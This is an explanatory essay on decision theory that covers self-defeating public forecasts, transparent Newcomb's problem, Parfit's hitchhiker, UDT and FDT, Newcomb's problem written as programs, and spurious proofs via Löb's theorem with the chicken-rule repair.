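Sometimes no public forecast can be correct. Scriven pointed out that voters may react abruptly when a forecast crosses 50%, because the predicted winner changes there. Suppose Bob would get 54%, but 8% of the voters desert him if a forecast shows him winning. He then gets 46% if the forecast puts him above 50%, and 54% otherwise, so every forecast is wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy,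 unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, handles abrupt reactions by letting the forecaster randomise. In Bob's case, the forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 50% or 50.1%. Over many elections, the forecasts average 50.05% and Bob averages 50%. Each forecast misses by about four points, but the errors cancel out in any test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike. Perdomo proves that forecasters can learn from past outcomes to pass many such tests without knowing R. Their average error on these tests shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations.

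An accurate forecast can still score badly if announcing it affects the event. Suppose that announcing probability p for an event makes its actual probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Only an announcement of 0.5 matches the probability it produces. Suppose also that the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between p and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Announcing 0.5 always gives a penalty of 0.25, the highest average penalty of any announcement. Announcing 1 makes the event 90% likely and gives an average penalty of only 0.1.

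This scoring rule rewards honesty when forecasts do not influence events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every rule of this kind can favour an untrue forecast when forecasts do influence events. Perdomo shows that a forecast can pass every calibration test and still have the largest possible average squared error.

### Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes

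In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the person can see into both boxes before choosing, so the contents of the box that may hold the larger prize reveal the prediction. If the predictor is slightly fallible, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, because the person already knows what is in them.

The predictor now needs a more careful rule. According to Arbital's online reference article *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, no predictor can fill the box if and only if the agent will take one box, for every possible agent. The rule fails for the contrary agent, which takes both boxes when it sees the million and one box when it doesn't.

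The predictor can avoid circularity by considering only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The table compares this full-box rule with one that depends on what the agent will actually do.

| If full / if empty | Contents that fit the actual-choice rule | Contents under the full-box rule | Payoff under the full-box rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box / one box | full | full | $1,000,000 |
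| Both / both | empty | empty | $1,000 |
| One box / both | full or empty | full | $1,000,000 |
| Both / one box | none | empty | $0 |

The full-box rule always gives one answer, because the predictor looks up a single entry in the agent's policy and that entry doesn't depend on what the predictor then does. But if the predictor is accurate, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it. For such an agent, the predictor has to work out the response to an input that the agent can never truthfully receive.

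If the agent is a program, the predictor can run it on the text "the box is full". The program returns "take both", so the predictor leaves the real box empty. The text is therefore false, but the program can't tell that from reading it.

A person who sees a full box and is about to take both should therefore suspect that the predictor has made a mistake, or that the scene isn't real. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* raises the second possibility, as Neal does for the closed-box problem. If the person may be inside the predictor's simulation, even CDT and EDT recommend taking one box. This argument applies only if the predictor simulates people, which a predictor who relies on a questionnaire doesn't do.

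### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a similar problem. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver will take the traveller to town only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay $100 on arrival. Once in town, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying.

If the driver is never wrong, a traveller who never pays never reaches town. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Perfect Predictor* points out that it is then unclear what the driver is predicting. "This traveller is in town" contradicts the rest of the problem, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so we could prove both that the traveller would pay in town and that the traveller would refuse.

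Chris Leong discusses several solutions in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*. One is to let the driver make rare mistakes. For example, the driver could draw a number from 1 to 10,000 and, if it is 1, pick up the traveller regardless of the prediction. Some travellers who never pay would then reach town, and we could ask what they do there. Leong objects that an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one.

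Alternatively, the driver could predict whether it is logically coherent for the traveller to be in town. Leong doubts that this means anything in practice, because it is hard to see how anyone could commit to an action in an impossible situation.

Leong's own solution separates the situation from the input that describes it. The traveller makes observations, such as "I was in the desert, and now I am in town". A fixed procedure turns these observations into a number that labels the world they describe, and the traveller's decision algorithm turns the number into an action. The algorithm can process the number for "town" even if no consistent world has this traveller in town. The driver predicts whatever the algorithm returns for that number. If the traveller is someone who never pays, the algorithm returns "don't pay", and the driver leaves without them.

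So although we can't sensibly ask what this traveller would do in town, we can ask what the traveller's algorithm returns when given the observations of someone in town. The answer may depend on details that wouldn't normally matter, because two descriptions of the same impossible situation are different inputs, and an algorithm can respond to them differently. Leong accepts that the problem must then specify exactly what the traveller observes.

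Leong also considers extending the method to questions like "What if the 1000th digit of pi were even?" We could ask how an agent would respond to being told that the digit is even, but Leong admits that this helps little in finding the answer.

### Choosing a whole policy

Leong later realised that UDT already uses something very similar. The policy a UDT agent chooses includes entries for observations it could never truthfully make. The hitchhiker's entry for "I am in town" can be "pay", which costs $100, or "refuse", which means dying in the desert. UDT recommends paying. With two transparent boxes, it recommends taking one box on seeing the million, because both policies with that entry earn $1,000,000.

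The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to this kind of reasoning in a discussion of functional decision theory (FDT), a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that is closely related to UDT. An FDT agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. Someone who sees a million dollars in the box knows it is there, but under FDT this knowledge is irrelevant, and they should leave the other $1,000 behind.

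Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate. Among people who would take both boxes on seeing the million, 1% find it and leave with $1,001,000, while the rest get $1,000. They average $11,000, compared with $990,000 for people who always take one box. But anyone who already sees the million would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The dispute is over whether they should still follow the policy that was best before they saw it.

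Schwarz also objects that an agent using FDT has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. Such an output is impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out probabilities under that supposition. The objection doesn't affect the table above, because the rules of the problem fix a payoff for every policy. It matters more when the agent is a particular program and knows its own code.

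### Source code that depends on the policy

Jessica Taylor tries to avoid these impossible suppositions in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A. It believes it can do X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X. The robot still wants to say that it could have done Y, but there is no consistent world in which A returns Y on those observations. Such an impossible world is called a logical counterfactual.

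Taylor suggests that the robot shouldn't hold its code fixed when it imagines doing Y. A robot that does Y after reading "your code is A" has a different policy from A, and one program can't have two policies. Its code must therefore be a different program, B, and an accurate report would have been "your code is B". The robot can imagine doing Y without contradiction because it imagines being a different program. B can never truthfully be told "your code is A", just as a committed two-boxer never sees a full box.

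The drawback is that the robot can no longer assume, as we normally do, that what an agent sees depends only on what it did earlier. In Taylor's account, what the robot reads about its code depends on its whole policy, including what it would do after reading. Taylor accepts that this makes problems harder to analyse, and says the theory is not yet well worked out.

In the comments on the post, a critic argued that the contradictions would reappear further back, for example between the robot's code and the process by which programmers wrote it. Taylor replied that the imagined past would change too. If the robot has code B, its programmers wrote B, and something earlier led them to write it.

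The critic then asked what such a different world would be like. Suppose a robot has repeatedly chosen between left, which always pays 10, and right, which pays 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine a world whose history produced a robot that goes right after this experience. That world could be very different from ours, and if the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that right pays 100 there, it values going right at 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. Since this is more than the 10 it expects from left, it goes right and gets 5.

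Taylor agreed that this is a problem, but thought it stranger to keep the code fixed, because we then have to suppose that a program built to maximise its reward computes that the worse option is better. It is more natural to conclude that a robot that goes right isn't a pure maximiser. Taylor also compared this to EDT and the smoking problem, where a choice is evidence about the chooser's genes. The robot's choice is evidence about where its code came from, and the critic's example shows how that evidence can lead it to choose badly.

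### Are counterfactuals circular?

Leong later argued that counterfactuals are circular, because we can understand them only by using them. If we justify a way of reasoning about counterfactuals by its usefulness, we have to imagine using other methods or facing other circumstances, and both are counterfactuals. The case for choosing by policy has this form, since it compares what would happen to the hitchhiker under different policies. We can't seem to do without counterfactuals, so Leong doesn't conclude that we should give them up.

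Leong offered a $1,000 prize for work on this idea. The winning entry, *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, replies that people invented counterfactuals but not causality. Many organisms with slightly different DNA arise through evolution, and the differences in how they fare reflect real causes. This selection favours agents that reason causally.

This may explain why agents use counterfactuals, and the explanation doesn't assume that agents already understand them. It helps less with Parfit's hitchhiker, because if the driver predicts perfectly, no population of travellers, however varied, includes one who reached town and refused to pay.

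## Newcomb's problem written as a program

When the agent is a program, Newcomb's problem can be written in four lines of code. Slepnev (2010) wrote it as a world program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. A world program calls the agent's program and computes the payoff. In the version below, U is the world program and A is the agent, which returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both.

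```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    visible = 1000 if A() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + visible
```

The first call to A is the prediction, and the second is the choice. Since A is deterministic and receives no input, both calls return the same number, so U returns either 1,000,000 or 1,000. The other two payoffs in Newcomb's table, $0 and $1,001,000, would occur only if the prediction were wrong.

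U has no input either, so its text, which includes A's text, already fixes what it returns. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) asks how an agent can control such a program. Nesov's answer is that A usually can't work out U's output in advance, but it can make the statement "A returns 1" true by returning 1. That also settles everything that follows from the statement, including what U returns.

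### Running the world to see what it pays

Suppose A has the text of U, which Kleene's theorem allows even though U's text includes A's. A could then run U and apply a rule such as "take one box if U returns a million, and both if it doesn't". U's first line calls A to fill the box, and A then runs U again. This repeats without end, so no copy of U gets past its first line and A never returns a choice.

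An outsider can see that this rule has two consistent answers. If A returns 1, U returns 1,000,000, and the rule gives 1. If A returns 2, U returns 1,000, and the rule gives 2. The reverse rule, "take both boxes if U returns a million, and one if it doesn't", has no consistent answer. A can't find this out by running U, because the run never ends under either rule.

Even if the run ended, A would get only the payoff of the action it actually takes. To choose, A would have to compare that payoff with the payoff of the other action.

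### Replacing the calls with a constant

A reader of Nesov's post suggested a repair. The agent takes the text of U, replaces every call to A with the number 1, and runs the result. It then does the same with 2 and returns whichever number paid more. The edited programs don't call A, so the regress never starts. With 1 in both places, U pays $1,000,000, and with 2 in both places it pays $1,000, so A takes one box.

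The agent has to replace both calls. If it replaces only the second, it treats the prediction as something its choice can't affect, as a CDT agent does.

| Calls the agent replaces | Payoff with 1 | Payoff with 2 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | one box |
| Only the choice, box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | both boxes |
| Only the choice, box empty | $0 | $1,000 | both boxes |

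An agent that replaces only the choice takes both boxes, whatever it believes about the prediction. The prediction call then also returns 2, so the agent gets $1,000. Nesov warns that the way a problem is written can encourage this mistake. If the world program receives the agent's action as a parameter, that parameter looks like the only thing the agent controls, although the prediction matters just as much.

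Substitution also handles a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of A, where the world program calls A once for each player. Each player does better when "cooperate" replaces both calls than when "defect" does, so A cooperates. If the calls pass different inputs, such as the player's number, a single constant is not enough and A has to try whole policies. With two actions and ten possible inputs, there are 1,024 policies.

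A reader of Slepnev's post asked what the post's method, which searches for proofs about U, adds to this simpler one. Slepnev answered "Admittedly, not much", except when the world program calls a different program that provably returns the same value as A.

### A predictor that runs a rewritten copy

Nesov uses this exception in the second version of the world program, where the predictor runs B, which always returns the same answer as A but doesn't otherwise resemble it.

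```
def U2():
    opaque = 1000000 if B() == 1 else 0
    visible = 1000 if A() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + visible
```

An agent that searches the text for calls to A finds only the second call. If B is A with the variables renamed, B also edits U2 and runs it. The edited program still calls B, which edits and runs U2 again, so the regress returns.

If B reaches the answer by a shorter route, the run ends. Whatever B returns, A calculates that returning 2 pays $1,000 more than returning 1, so A returns 2. B is equivalent to A, so it also returns 2, and the agent gets $1,000.

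The predictor writes its copy, B, to match whichever agent is going to play. B returns 2 for this agent, so with B fixed, taking one box would have paid nothing. But if the agent had recognised B as a version of itself and replaced both calls, it would have taken one box, the predictor's copy would have done the same, and the agent would have received $1,000,000.

The world program needn't contain A's own text. Nesov points out that the choice could also appear in a rewritten form, for example if a compiler translated the agent before installing it in a robot. The agent would then find no calls to replace, so both edited programs would be the same as the original and substitution would give the agent nothing to compare.

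No general method can find all the rewritten copies, just as none can recognise every program equivalent to "always output 0". Rice's theorem extends that result to every property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on what a program computes. "Returns the same answers as A" is such a property.

An agent can still recognise particular copies despite the theorem. It can easily spot one that differs only in its variable names, and it can look for proofs that two programs give the same output. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* proposes an agent with a Simulator module, which runs a piece of code for at most L steps, and a Correlator module, which looks for proofs, up to length P, that two pieces of code give the same output. Any such limit leaves some equivalent programs unrecognised, and a predictor could hide its copy by choosing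 one of them.

Nesov concludes that a problem shouldn't specify where the agent's decision matters. The agent should start from the text of the world program and work out for itself what depends on its choice. It can do this without editing the text if it can prove statements such as "if A returns 1, then U returns 1,000,000". *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* notes that this statement follows from the text of U alone.

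### The anti-Newcomb problem

An agent can also recognise itself in too many places. Kosoy's *Identity and quining in UDT* describes an "anti-Newcomb problem" in which this lowers the agent's payoff. The predictor fills the opaque box by the usual rule, but it simulates a UDT agent in the player's place, whoever the player is.

If the player is a UDT agent, it finds its own source code in both the prediction and the choice. The problem then looks exactly like Newcomb's, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The predictor therefore always fills the box, and a CDT agent, which takes both, gets $1,001,000. A UDT agent that could rewrite itself before the game would become a two-boxer, because the predictor would still simulate the original UDT program. Kosoy takes this as a sign that something is wrong with UDT, though not as an argument for CDT.

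Kosoy argues that UDT agents go wrong by identifying themselves by source code alone, which is too little information. A programmer who installs an agent in a robot knows where the agent is. The agent has no good reason to think it is also somewhere else just because the same code is running there.

Kosoy's repair identifies the agent by its origin. A precursor, which may be a programmer or an earlier version of the agent, produces the successor that will play. Ordinary UDT evaluates a policy π by the expected utility if the agent's source code computes π. Kosoy's successor evaluates π by the expected utility if the precursor produces a program that computes π. The successor then follows the best policy. Both expectations involve logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of computations that the agent hasn't carried out.

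| Program the precursor builds | Newcomb's problem | Predictor simulates UDT | Predictor simulates Kosoy's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates the agent that the precursor builds, so the precursor should build a one-boxer. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the simulated UDT agent takes one box regardless of what the precursor builds, so the precursor should build a two-boxer. The successor reasons in the same way and gets both problems right.

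The last column covers a predictor that simulates an agent using the correct theory, whatever that theory is. Kosoy expects such an agent to take both boxes and get $1,000. A commenter objected that the agent's own theory determines what is in the box here, so the agent could take one box and get $1 million.

Kosoy replied by taking the precursor's point of view. If the correct theory recommended one box, the opaque box would be full, and a precursor would do better to build a two-boxer and collect $1,001,000. A rational precursor therefore wouldn't build what the theory recommended. If the theory recommends both boxes, the opaque box is empty, and no other program would earn more than $1,000. The critic summarized the disagreement as being over whether to look for the fixed point of a process, as Kosoy does, or the largest payoff.

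The first version of the repair can fail when the predictor simulates Kosoy's own theory. The successor may suspect that the program its precursor built also reasons by that theory. Its choice would then be correlated with the simulation, and it might take one box after all. Kosoy's solution is for the successor to imagine that the precursor built a lookup table, which lists an answer for every input and does no reasoning. An agent that reads just 100 bits needs a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰, so Kosoy also suggests searching over ordinary programs, with a time limit so that the search can't go on forever.

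Wei Dai raised the further difficulty that a successor with more computing power than its precursor can simulate the precursor and compute what it built. The successor then has to evaluate what would happen if the precursor had built something else, even though it has already computed that the precursor did not. Kosoy suggested that the successor estimate the payoffs with only as much computing power as the precursor had, and use the rest to compare more policies.

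Others complained that the anti-Newcomb problem proves too much, because someone can design a problem to punish any decision theory. For example, a proton beam could destroy every computer that starts to run a particular algorithm. Kosoy excludes this case because the payoff depends on the algorithm itself and not only on what it decides. But the predictor could simulate the correct theory and penalise any player who makes the same decision, so a deterministic agent using that theory would always lose. Kosoy answers this by letting agents choose at random, so that players using other theories match the simulation just as often. If the predictor instead compares the probabilities of the player's actions with those of the simulated agent, Kosoy's agents need random bits that all their copies share and the predictor can't see. One commenter replied that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor.

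### What a perfect predictor needs

A predictor can copy a program like A exactly, but copying a person is much harder. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the task "you-complete" because people can base their choice on anything, such as the number of letters in their first-grade teacher's name. Nobody can say in advance which facts will matter, so the predictor needs all of them. A computer that could simulate many people would be solving a "you-hard" problem, since it could bring other people into being as well.

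A student objected that limited data would be enough to predict people most of the time. Aaronson agreed, and said he had once written a simple program that guessed whether people would type "f" or "d" next. It was right about 70% of the time. Even Aaronson couldn't beat it, but one student, who said that he "just used his free will", reduced its accuracy to exactly 50%.

Neal argues that in Newcomb's problem, Eve should take both boxes if the predictor uses statistics about groups of people, but only one if it simulates her thoughts.

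For the statistical method, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor might use church records, library loans or bowling scores to predict people's choices with 80% accuracy. Eve mustn't know too much about the method, or she may be able to infer what is in the box before she chooses. This could happen if she is a philosophy student and the predictor asked her only about that.

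Neal's main argument uses a simpler "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. The predictor fills every opaque box if most people would take one box, and otherwise leaves every opaque box empty. Eve knows that either 80% or 20% of people would take one box, and considers these equally likely. If she sees herself as typical, taking one box should make her 80% confident that most people would do the same, and so that her opaque box is full. Taking one box then has an expected value of $800,000 under EDT, compared with $201,000 for taking both.

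But either all the boxes are full or all are empty, so people who take both always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor only because both groups treat their own choice as evidence of what the majority does. The usual taunt against two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?", therefore doesn't apply here.

Neal extends this to individual predictions based on statistics. If Eve knew which features of her background had influenced both her choice and the prediction, she should take both boxes. This is true whatever the influences are, so Neal concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know them. The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this step in a similar argument. Eve's choice is evidence about the box before she learns about the influences but not afterwards, so Ahmed regards the two situations as different problems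 that can have different answers. The impersonal version doesn't settle this disagreement, because a defender of EDT can recommend one box there too.

### Eve or her simulation

The statistical method can't predict someone whose choice depends on a chance memory or a broken pencil, so Neal's near-perfect predictor has to scan Eve's brain and simulate both her deliberation and the room around her. If the simulation is conscious, Eve can't tell whether she is the real Eve or the simulated one, so she gives each a probability of 1/2.

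If she is real, taking one box instead of both costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Under CDT, the expected gain from taking one box is therefore

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

Under EDT, the gain is $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is accurate, this is about twice as much, because Eve's choice is also evidence that the other Eve will choose the same way.

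The program U gives the same numbers without any assumption about consciousness. Changing only the prediction call's output from 2 to 1 adds $1,000,000 to the payoff, and changing only the choice call's output from 2 to 1 subtracts $1,000. A can't tell which call it is answering, and if it considers them equally likely, the average gain from changing one output is $499,500. Substitution changes both outputs at once and gains $999,000.

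Neal's argument works only if the simulated Eve cares how much money the real Eve gets. If she doesn't, she should choose as though she were real, and CDT recommends both boxes again. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which one she is. The argument also fails if simulations aren't conscious, because Eve would then know that she is real. Neal would treat that case like prediction by statistics.

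Such a predictor may be impossible to build. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of an unknown physical state. A rougher copy of a person might be enough, but Neal suspects that for some people it would often choose differently from the original. A program running in an artificial environment can be copied exactly, and a faster computer could run the copy before the original chooses. Neal doesn't assume that the right answer for such a program is the same as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs amount to two conscious beings or one.

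If the copies can toss their own coins, they don't have to make the same choice. Suppose the real Eve and one simulation each take one box with probability p. Aaronson calculates that she gets $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) on average, so she does best with p = 1. But if the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, Neal finds that the best p is about 0.99983. The prediction doesn't change if only one simulation takes both boxes, so the real Eve can take both boxes about once in 6,000 games. This earns her an average of eight cents more per game than always taking one box. Neal uses this gain to argue against treating Eve and her simulations as one person who must make one choice.

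### Is Newcomb's problem a paradox of self-reference?

Some philosophers think neither answer is right because the problem itself is defective. Slezak (2006), in *Demons, Deceivers And Liars*, calls this the "no box" view and counts Sorensen, Priest, and Maitzen and Wilson among its supporters. Richard Jeffrey once accepted Newcomb problems as genuine decision problems but later compared them to Escher's staircase, which always climbs yet returns to where it started. When Aaronson asked his class to vote, there were nine votes for one box, one for both and nine for calling the question meaningless, though many people voted twice.

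Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that the predictor disguises a game that Eve is playing against herself. He starts from the statements that Eve chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts and that the predictor predicts whatever Eve chooses. If the predictor is reliable, we can replace the prediction with the choice. The result, "Eve chooses the opposite of whatever she chooses", has the same form as the liar sentence.

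The first statement is the weak point, because Newcomb's problem doesn't require Eve to oppose the prediction, and nothing in U corresponds to such a requirement. If A always returns 1 or always returns 2, the prediction is correct and the payoff is definite. Slezak's statement roughly describes someone who hopes to pass as a one-boxer and then take both boxes. A perfect predictor makes that plan impossible, but that doesn't make the problem contradictory. Gaifman made a similar reply about Adam's bonus for acting irrationally.

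The derivation also requires the prediction and the choice to match every time, but the predictor in Slezak's own version is right only 95% of the time. Eve can therefore take both boxes when the predictor expected her to take one, and she gets $1,001,000. Neal's town supports this reply, because a situation that people could set up can't contain a contradiction.

EDT and CDT still disagree when the predictor is imperfect. In this sense, Aaronson is right that a predictor with 90% accuracy still leaves a paradox. Some people accept this for a fallible predictor but think an infallible one changes the answer. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that this view is irrational and results from a well-known cognitive illusion.

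Slezak also proposes a laboratory version. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, so a computer could fill the box in that interval. Neal objects that half a second is far too short for the deliberation that makes the problem interesting.

In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson (2003) raise a different objection, which they say applies however reliable the predictor is. Eve has to believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take. They ask in which circumstances she will take them. She will take them in circumstances where she believes that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take, but this repeats the phrase "how many boxes she will take", which needed explaining in the first place. They conclude that a full description would be infinitely long, so nobody can understand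 the problem.

They reject "those circumstances" as an answer because it doesn't say what the circumstances are. But a finite text can specify itself, as a quine does, and U describes the whole situation in four lines plus the text of A. In U, "how many boxes she will take" refers to the number the second call to A returns. An agent that tries to find this number by running U faces an infinite regress, but that is a fault in its method. An agent that replaces the calls avoids the regress.

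A real contradiction arises if Eve can consult the predictor and do the opposite, like Scriven's contrary chooser. When a student raised this case, Aaronson agreed that the predictor would fail if the chooser had a copy of its computer, but in Newcomb's problem the chooser doesn't have one. If A could call B and always return the other number, B's answer would differ from A's whenever B gave one, so B couldn't be the equivalent copy that U2 needs.

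## An agent that reasons by proof about its own code

An agent A that works by proof reads its own source code and that of the world program U, looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It doesn't have to find the calls to itself in U, and it avoids the regress because it never runs U.

The agent writes its proofs in a formal system, a set of axioms and rules for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Programs and their runs can be encoded as numbers, so PA can prove facts about them. If a program stops and returns 2, PA has a proof of this that follows the run step by step.

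In Newcomb's problem, the useful proofs are short because the payoff for each action follows from the text of U. If the predictor runs a rewritten copy B, the agent must also prove that B() = A().

### The $5-and-$10 problem

This method can fail on a much easier choice. Action 1 takes a $5 bill and action 2 takes a $10 bill:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    return 10
```

In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If A takes the $5, then A() = 2 is false, so "if A() = 2, then U() = 0" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000,000" are both true. PA can prove both by writing out A's run. Decision theorists call such proofs spurious because they show nothing about what taking the $10 would achieve.

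Spurious proofs can harm the agent only if it finds them before it chooses. Suppose it finds a proof of "if A() = 2, then U() = 0" before the natural proof, and stops searching. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5. This makes A() = 2 false, so the conditional is true and the proof contains no mistake.

People rarely get stuck like this. In a discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski considers someone who knows that they will take the $10. They may believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to do it, but this does no harm because they take the $10 anyway. The agent's absurd belief, however, is about the better option, so it takes the $5 and never discovers the mistake.

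Löb's theorem shows how the agent can find such a proof before choosing, even though the proof seems to depend on the choice.

### Löb's theorem

The notation □X means "PA proves X", so □X → X means that if PA proves X, then X is true. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X. PA therefore proves □X → X only for statements X that it also proves.

The derivation uses three properties of provability, which Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* lists as the derivability conditions:

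- If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- PA proves □X → □□X.

Assume that PA proves □X → X. Let L be the sentence "if PA proves L, then X". L can refer to itself by the same trick as a quine. PA can then reason as follows:

1. L is equivalent to □L → X. By the first two conditions, □L therefore implies □□L → □X.
2. By the third condition, □L implies □□L. So □L implies □X.
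3. By assumption, □X implies X. So □L implies X.
4. Step 3 is what L states, so PA has proved L. By the first condition, PA also proves □L, and with step 3 this gives X.

If X is the false statement 0 = 1, then □X → X amounts to "PA is consistent". By Löb's theorem, if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem also shows that PA proves the sentence "PA proves this sentence", because that sentence follows from its own provability. The similar sentence "This sentence is true" is not settled in this way, since it can consistently be either true or false.

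### A proof that makes itself true

Benja Fallenstein first noticed that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* constructs one for the $5-and-$10 problem. A separate program, Q, searches for a proof and gives it to the agent. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it solves the problem in its own way.

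Let X be the statement "if A returns 1, then U returns 5, and if A doesn't return 1, then U returns at most 5". The program Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X. X refers to Q because a proof is too short to quote itself in full. Q also refers to X, and quining again makes this mutual reference possible.

Suppose PA proves X. Then Q finds the proof, A checks it and returns 1, and U returns 5. This makes both halves of X true, the first because U returns 5 and the second because A returns 1. So if PA proves X, X is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

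Someone has to design Q to cause this failure, but a badly behaved proof searcher can also arise by accident. Suppose U performs a long calculation before it returns the 10. The natural proof has to cover the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never reaches that part of U. If the agent starts with the actions that are likely to have the shortest proofs, it may find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ends in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right action for the wrong reason.

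Limiting the length of the search doesn't remove the danger, because Löb's theorem has a bounded version. Critch proved it in 2019 for proofs up to a given length, assuming among other things that PA can verify a proof of length ℓ with a second proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this assumption with a theorem that allows the second proof's length to be polynomial in ℓ.

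### Would a little randomness help?

In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, a reader suggested giving each action at least an infinitesimal probability. Nobody could then prove that the agent won't take the $10.

Garrabrant replied with a case in which the agent and its twin, an identical copy, each choose between $5 and $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent disregards proofs about its own action, because there is always a chance that it will do something else. But it can prove, by Löb's theorem, that its twin takes the $5, in which case taking the $10 would pay nothing. It can also prove that the twins act alike, in which case taking the $10 would pay $10. If the agent takes the $5 whenever its proofs conflict, both twins take the $5, so what each proved about the other is true.

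The reader answered that each twin has its own infinitesimal chance of acting differently, so the agent can't prove that they act alike. Garrabrant objects more generally that such private randomness separates the agent from its environment. The designer has already decided what stays the same when the agent's action changes, which the agent was supposed to work out.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose A normally takes both boxes, but each call to A has a small, independent chance of returning a random action. If the second call returns 1 (one box), this is no evidence about the first call, which almost certainly returned 2 (both boxes). Taking one box then looks $1,000 worse, as it does under CDT. To avoid this, both calls would have to return the same random action at the same time, and the designer would again have to tell the agent where its copies are.

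### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov found a repair that doesn't need randomness. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* can consult a device that always knows whether a program will stop. A program that searches for a proof stops only if the proof exists, so the device can also tell the agent whether a formal system S proves a given statement. The agent follows three steps:

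1. For each action a in turn, if S proves that A() ≠ a, return a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

The post calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", and others call it the chicken rule. If S proves that the agent won take an action, the agent takes that action. Therefore, if S proves only true statements, it can never prove that the agent won't take a particular action.

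Two lemmas show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". Both follow from the text of U, whatever A does.

**Lemma 2.** S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S also proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 42". U can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove that A() ≠ 1. The agent would then return 1 in the first step, so S would have proved a false statement. The same argument applies to action 2.

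So the agent finds exactly one payoff for each action in step 2 and takes one box in step 3. In the $5-and-$10 problem, it finds $5 and $10 and takes the $10. The argument also covers a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the agent.

Lemma 2 assumes that S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. The post originally assumed only that S is consistent, until a reader pointed out that this wasn't enough. For example, let S be PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent". S is consistent, because PA can't prove its own consistency. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so S proves that S proves A() ≠ 1. S therefore proves that the agent returns 1 at the first check, and so that A() ≠ 2. The real agent finds no proof of A() ≠ 1, because S is consistent and proves A() = 1. It moves on to action 2, finds the proof of A() ≠ 2, and returns 2, which gets it $1,000.

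S can't prove Lemma 2, because that would require proving its own consistency. We can prove the lemma in a stronger system, such as the standard set theory ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. The repair depends on this difference, because S can't rule out any action even though we can work out from outside S what the agent does.

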